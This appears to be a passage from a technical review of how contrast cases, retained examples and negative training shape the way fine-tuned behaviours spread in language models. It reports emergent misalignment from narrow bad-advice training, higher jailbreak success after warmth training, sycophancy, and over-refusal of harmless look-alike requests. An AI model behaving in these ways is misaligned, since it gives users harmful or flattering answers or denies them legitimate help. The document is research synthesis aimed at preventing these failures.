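But the behaviour in contrast cases can also spread. After Gautam and colleagues trained a Gemma model to stay calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers, attempts to make it comply with harmful requests succeeded 87% of the time, up from 49%. They suggest the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, even when it should refuse.

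## How negatives and contrast cases affect spread across topics and concepts

A behaviour learned in one subject can also spread to others. A model that learns to give unsafe medical advice may start giving unsafe advice about home repairs. If developers add contrast cases and the home-repair advice becomes safer, the model may have learned a narrower behaviour, or it may just have learned the medical behaviour less well. To tell these apart, we have to compare models that give unsafe medical advice equally often.

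### The probit line

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regularity that helps with this comparison. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice or sycophancy in one domain, using many different training settings, and measured how often each model showed the behaviour in that domain and in others. The two rates followed an approximately straight line after a transformation:

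$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate in the trained domain and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the rate in another domain. The probit function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes +1 and 16% becomes −1. The slope $\beta$ measures how strongly the behaviour outside the domain rises with the behaviour inside it.

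With an invented intercept of −1 and a slope of 0.6, the line gives these rates:

| Trained domain | Probit | Probit in the other domain | Other domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16% | −1 | −1.6 | 5% |
| 50% | 0 | −1.0 | 16% |
| 84% | +1 | −0.4 | 34% |

Suppose that after training without contrast cases, a model shows the behaviour 84% of the time where it was trained and 34% of the time elsewhere. If adding contrast cases reduces these rates to 50% and 16%, the model is still on the line that the original training follows, and stopping that training earlier would have had the same effect. If the first rate stays at 84% and the second falls to 16%, the behaviour has become narrower.

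Mukherjee and colleagues combined the results of all five models for each of 14 pairs of domains, and the line explained at least 90% of the variation in every pair. Common ways of restraining training mostly moved models along the line. For Qwen2.5-14B, the slope changed by at most 0.13 when they varied the weight decay, which penalises large parameters, or replaced full training with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. Training only the last three layers reduced the slope for unsafe advice by a median of 0.28, but had no such effect for sycophancy.

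The line is less reliable for a model that was not used to fit it. For unsafe advice, lines fitted to four of the models explained a median of 67% of the variation in the fifth. One new run below the line is therefore weak evidence of narrowing. A better comparison is with the same model trained on the same data without contrast cases. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test contrast cases. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This also suggests that the usual training settings offer little control over spread.

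### Narrow bad advice and broad misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the most studied kind of spread between topics. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but behave normally otherwise. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

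The first approach was to mix in good advice from other domains. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. Reducing that share to a twelfth brought general misalignment to 0%, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. It had barely learned the behaviour, so this mixture did not teach it to give bad advice only in medicine.

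They then added a KL penalty that kept the model close to the original on questions from other domains. GPT-4o wrote these questions to resemble the medical ones as closely as possible, each with a good and a bad answer. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions, a clear case of narrowing. The bad answers may have contributed, because at each point in a bad answer the penalty keeps the next bad word as improbable as it was in the original model. SFT on good advice never trains on text that has already gone wrong. A run with the penalty on good answers alone would show how much the bad ones contribute.

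Turner, Soligo and colleagues also investigated why the narrow behaviour is harder to learn. The broadly misaligned model fitted the medical data better and needed a smaller change to its parameters. When they removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training, it became broadly misaligned. With a weak penalty, a model could look narrow, but scaling up the learned change brought the general misalignment back.

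Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, got much better results by mixing in other data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad answers in four domains and added only 5% ordinary replies to harmless requests on many subjects. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, first to general questions and then in the trained domain.

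| Domain | Bad answers only | Random ordinary replies | Selected ordinary replies | KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.6 / 51.7 | 0.3 / 52.8 | 0.4 / 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.3 / 21.2 | 0.8 / 21.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 / 51.7 | 4.4 / 52.0 | 1.5 / 52.4 | 1.6 / 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 / 16.8 | 1.4 / 17.2 | 1.3 / 18.2 | 2.0 / 6.6 |

The ordinary replies pass the test in all four domains, because general misalignment falls by more than three quarters while misalignment in the trained domain hardly changes. Each figure comes from a single run, but the same pattern in four domains is hard to attribute to chance. The run with only bad answers is close to the right control, but it lacks an equal amount of unrelated text.

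The KL penalty reduces both rates here, unlike in the experiment by Turner, Soligo and colleagues. This is probably because Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the bad answers themselves, so it worked against what the model was being trained to learn. Weaker learning doesn't explain the whole effect, though, because a probit line through the two medical results would need a slope of about 3, whereas the slopes that Mukherjee and colleagues report for unsafe advice are mostly below 1.

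The selected replies were chosen with the help of models that were already misaligned. Kaczér and colleagues scored each reply by

$$s = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{mis}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{al}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{al}} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mis}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{al}}$ are the average losses per token under misaligned models and the aligned model, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. If a reply has a loss of 1.5 under the misaligned models and 1.0 under the aligned one, it scores about 0.5. High-scoring replies are those that a misaligned model would be least likely to write. Information about bad behaviour can therefore improve the choice of contrast cases, even though training never pushes a bad answer down.

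A third study found little benefit from mixing. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues added about 300 helpful and harmless replies to bad medical advice and trained Qwen3-8B on the mixture. General alignment became slightly worse. Giving the added replies more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned less of the medical behaviour. The number of examples can't explain why Kaczér and colleagues got a different result, since their 5% amounted to about 270 examples. Variety may matter more, since a more diverse safety dataset also worked better for Azarbal and colleagues. Azarbal and colleagues also used a stricter threshold that counted milder lapses as misaligned.

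The same study includes a rare test of rejected responses outside the training domain. Alongside the medical training, Azarbal and colleagues ran DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. With the total number of samples held equal, this gave a better trade-off between medical learning and general alignment than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good answers. But a KL penalty on the good answers, with no rejected responses, was also among the best methods. Unlike SFT, both DPO and the KL penalty compare the model with its original version, so the benefit may come from that comparison rather than from the rejected answers.

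### Correcting a model after training

Developers can also add good examples after a model has become misaligned. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same work, 120 examples were enough to bring measured misalignment to 0%. A similar amount of training on good health advice brought it to 0.5%.

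Neither correction used negative examples. After further training, the model corrected with secure code wrote less insecure code than the one corrected with health advice. Secure code directly contradicts the original lesson, so some of its success should come from unlearning that lesson. Health advice seems to reduce the spread to other topics while leaving more of the insecure coding in place.

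Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that such results can depend on answer length. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model and make it resistant to the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again, and they report that the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared.

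This does not refute OpenAI's result. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the length difference was in the safe answers that Rao and colleagues generated themselves. On that paper's reading, matching the lengths removed the apparent immunity to further bad training, not the misalignment itself. Still, anyone who adds contrast cases should check whether those cases differ from the target examples in unintended ways.

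A low score after correction may also depend on which topics the test covers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the questions mentioned the sea, some answers were misaligned, including 8.7% of those to a user who was bored on a fishing trip. The safe recipes had taught the model to limit the bad behaviour, but it still extended beyond recipes to other questions about the sea.

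### Which topics the contrast cases should cover

Behaviour that is good in one topic can also spread to another where it is wrong. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four models on 1,000 examples of appropriate advice, such as telling researchers to keep and share their data. The models then gave similar advice about the private data of app users. The rate of misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. Training on animal breeding, where selection by sex is normal, had a larger effect on questions about gender equality.

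Filtering out bad examples would not have prevented the privacy errors, because every training answer was acceptable in its own context. General safety data did not reliably help either. Bakman and colleagues added up to 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 on research data, and privacy errors remained high, but adding good answers to privacy questions substantially reduced them.

Broad ordinary replies succeeded in the work of Kaczér and colleagues, but against a different kind of spread. Emergent misalignment changes how a model behaves on many subjects, so contrast cases on many subjects can expose the error. The privacy errors appeared mainly in one domain, which general safety examples seldom cover. Bakman and colleagues found that training shifted the model's hidden vectors for research and privacy questions in similar directions, apparently because the questions had a similar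 structure. Rewording the questions reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

Azarbal and colleagues also found in another experiment that contrast cases had to be close to the target task. They trained Gemma-2B on arithmetic problems in which users sometimes proposed an answer, which was always right. The model learned to agree, even with wrong answers that it could have corrected. Adding examples in which the assistant corrected a user about capital cities did not prevent this sycophancy on arithmetic problems, but adding corrections on the same kind of problem did. The results varied widely between runs, so the ranking of methods in this experiment is uncertain.

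### Refusing harmless requests

A model may learn to refuse harmless requests if its refusal training lacks contrast cases that closely resemble the harmful requests. If every training example that mentions killing is a harmful request followed by a refusal, the examples fit both the rule "refuse harmful requests" and the rule "refuse requests that mention killing". The model may then refuse to explain how to kill a stuck computer process.

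In a toy model, the log-odds of refusal are $-5 + a + w + h$. The term $a$ applies to every request, $w$ only to those with a dangerous word, and $h$ only to those with a harmful purpose. All three start at zero. To refuse 95% of harmful requests, the log-odds must rise by 8, and training on harmful requests alone splits this increase equally among the three terms. The table shows the refusal rates after the smallest change to the terms that fits each dataset.

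| Training data | Harmful request | Harmless request with a dangerous word | Ordinary request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests only | 95% | 58% | 9% |
| Ordinary requests added | 95% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Harmless look-alikes added | 95% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Ordinary requests teach the model not to refuse everything, but only the look-alikes teach it that the dangerous word is irrelevant. The refusal rate on harmful requests is the same in each row, so the behaviour has become narrower rather than weaker. Real models have many overlapping features and have already learned a lot about harm, so we should not expect such a clean separation in them.

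In 2023 Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that a few hundred safety examples made Llama models much safer, but that too many made them refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. XSTest, a benchmark that Paul Röttger and colleagues published the same year, measures such refusals with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that contrast with them. Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model, with its default system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. OR-Bench, from 2024, extended the approach to about 80,000 prompts and found that safer models usually refused more harmless requests too, which suggests a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

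Matched safe prompts can improve that trade-off. FalseReject, a dataset that Zhehao Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, contains about 16,000 harmless requests that look harmful, with helpful answers. Fine-tuning on it substantially reduced unnecessary refusals without making the models less safe overall. But the answers also include explicit reasoning about why a request is acceptable, so part of the benefit may come from that reasoning rather than from the matched prompts.

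Safety examples used as contrast cases can cause a related problem. In the selection method of Kaczér and colleagues, many of the highest-scoring replies were refusals, because misaligned models rarely refuse. Training on these refusals made answers to general questions less coherent, so the team filtered out most of the refusals.

All these matched examples train the model to imitate a reply. To find out whether negatives add anything, we would need to train one model on pairs in which a helpful answer is preferred to a refusal of the same safe request, and compare it with a model trained to imitate the helpful answers alone.

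### Neighbouring facts in unlearning

In unlearning, forgetting can spread from one fact to related facts, because they share parameters. The negative preference optimization (NPO) loss does not protect the related facts, so developers add retained examples, which train the model to keep answering questions about them.

In an example with two parameters, the gradient of the log-probability is (2, 1) for the fact to forget and (2, −1) and (2, 0) for two neighbours. A small step changes each log-probability by the inner product of the step and the corresponding gradient. The table compares a step of −(2, 1), chosen only to lower the log-probability of the unwanted fact, with a step of −(1.25, 2.5), which also keeps the first neighbour's log-probability fixed. The changes shown are proportional to the learning rate.

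| Training | Fact to forget | First neighbour | Second neighbour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forget only | −5 | −3 | −4 |
| Forget, with the first neighbour retained | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |

The retained neighbour loses nothing, and the other neighbour loses less than before, although the model never trained on it. The model still forgets the unwanted fact just as much, so the smaller losses reflect narrower forgetting. This requires a parameter change about 25% larger. If the retained neighbour's gradient pointed in exactly the same direction as the unwanted fact's, no step could remove the fact without also harming the neighbour.

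In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from a model by disrupting its hidden vectors on texts containing that knowledge. The model's general knowledge barely suffered, but its scores on ordinary exam questions about virology and computer security fell much more. The texts used to preserve its other knowledge were Wikipedia articles on all sorts of subjects, so they did little to distinguish the hazardous material from harmless material on neighbouring subjects.

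Hwan Chang and Hwanhee Lee found in 2025 that unlearning facts about a person did the most damage on questions with a similar sentence structure, even when those questions were about something else. Using such questions as retained examples protected them, and preserved the remaining knowledge about as well as, or better than, other choices. Bakman and colleagues likewise found that training shifts similarly structured questions together.

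Similarity in meaning can also affect how training spreads. Azarbal and colleagues taught Gemma-2B a simple rule for assigning colours to points, then reversed the colours only for prompts containing a word for a positive emotion. The model stopped following the original rule for every other kind of word as well. Adding a few examples with foods, animals or objects eventually restored the rule for other categories too. Words for negative emotions, which were closest in meaning to the positive ones, were the hardest to protect.

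Unlearning can also damage behaviour. In 2025, Erum Mushtaq and colleagues removed a model's refusals in one domain, such as cybersecurity, and found that the model also refused less in unrelated domains. A small set of retained examples from the affected domains largely restored the refusals there, while the model still complied more in the target domain.

These comparisons show what retained examples contribute, because they keep the forgetting training the same and change only the retained set. They do not show that the negative gradient is necessary. Testing that would require a positive-only control, in which the model learns to imitate a replacement answer, such as "I don't know", alongside the same retained examples. The test would compare the damage from the two methods at the same level of forgetting.

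### Warmth without compliance

Changing the positive examples can also limit a side effect. Earlier work had found that training models to sound warm made them more sycophantic and less accurate. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) suspected that warm training conversations rarely show an assistant maintaining its position when challenged. They had GPT-4o rewrite about 3,000 exchanges so that the user was blunt and sceptical and the assistant stayed calm and friendly, and they used no responses as negative examples.

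They compared this paired rewrite with one that made only the assistant warmer and one that made only the user more sceptical. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, followed by a warmth score based on how well each reply fits phrases such as "My friend said".

| Model | Before training | Warm assistant | Sceptical user | Paired rewrite | Warmth, warm assistant | Warmth, paired rewrite |
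| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 56.3 | 22.3 | 27.7 | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7 | 36.0 | 32.3 | 26.7 | 0.050 | 0.034 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 49.0 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 0.042 | 0.053 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 38.0 | 51.7 | 18.0 | 42.3 | 0.035 | 0.036 |

The paired rewrite does better than the warm assistant on all four models. But on Llama and Mistral it also produces less warmth, so some of the improvement may come from learning less of the target behaviour. Qwen and SmolLM offer a fairer comparison because they are at least as warm with the paired rewrite. Harmful requests succeed 8 to 9 points less often on these two models, but neither difference is statistically significant after correcting for testing four models.

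On a second set of attacks, the harmful-response rate fell significantly on SmolLM, from 76.6% to 62.3%, but rose on Qwen, from 32.1% to 37.7%. In an experiment on mental-health conversations, the paired rewrite was safer than the warm one on both tests for all four models. These results are reasonable evidence that better positive examples can reduce the side effect, though the size of the reduction depends on the model.

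It is less clear which change in the data was responsible. Making only the user sceptical gave the lowest success rate on three models, but that version also kept the original, less warm replies. There was no run on the unmodified exchanges to separate these effects. The instructions for the paired rewrite also told GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests when needed, though Cheung and Yang state that the source conversations contained no such requests.

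The safety tests counted a reply as safe if it contained a standard refusal phrase. When asked for instructions on torture, the model trained on the paired rewrite apologised and said it did not understand the question. Cheung and Yang did not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the model may also have become more cautious about those.
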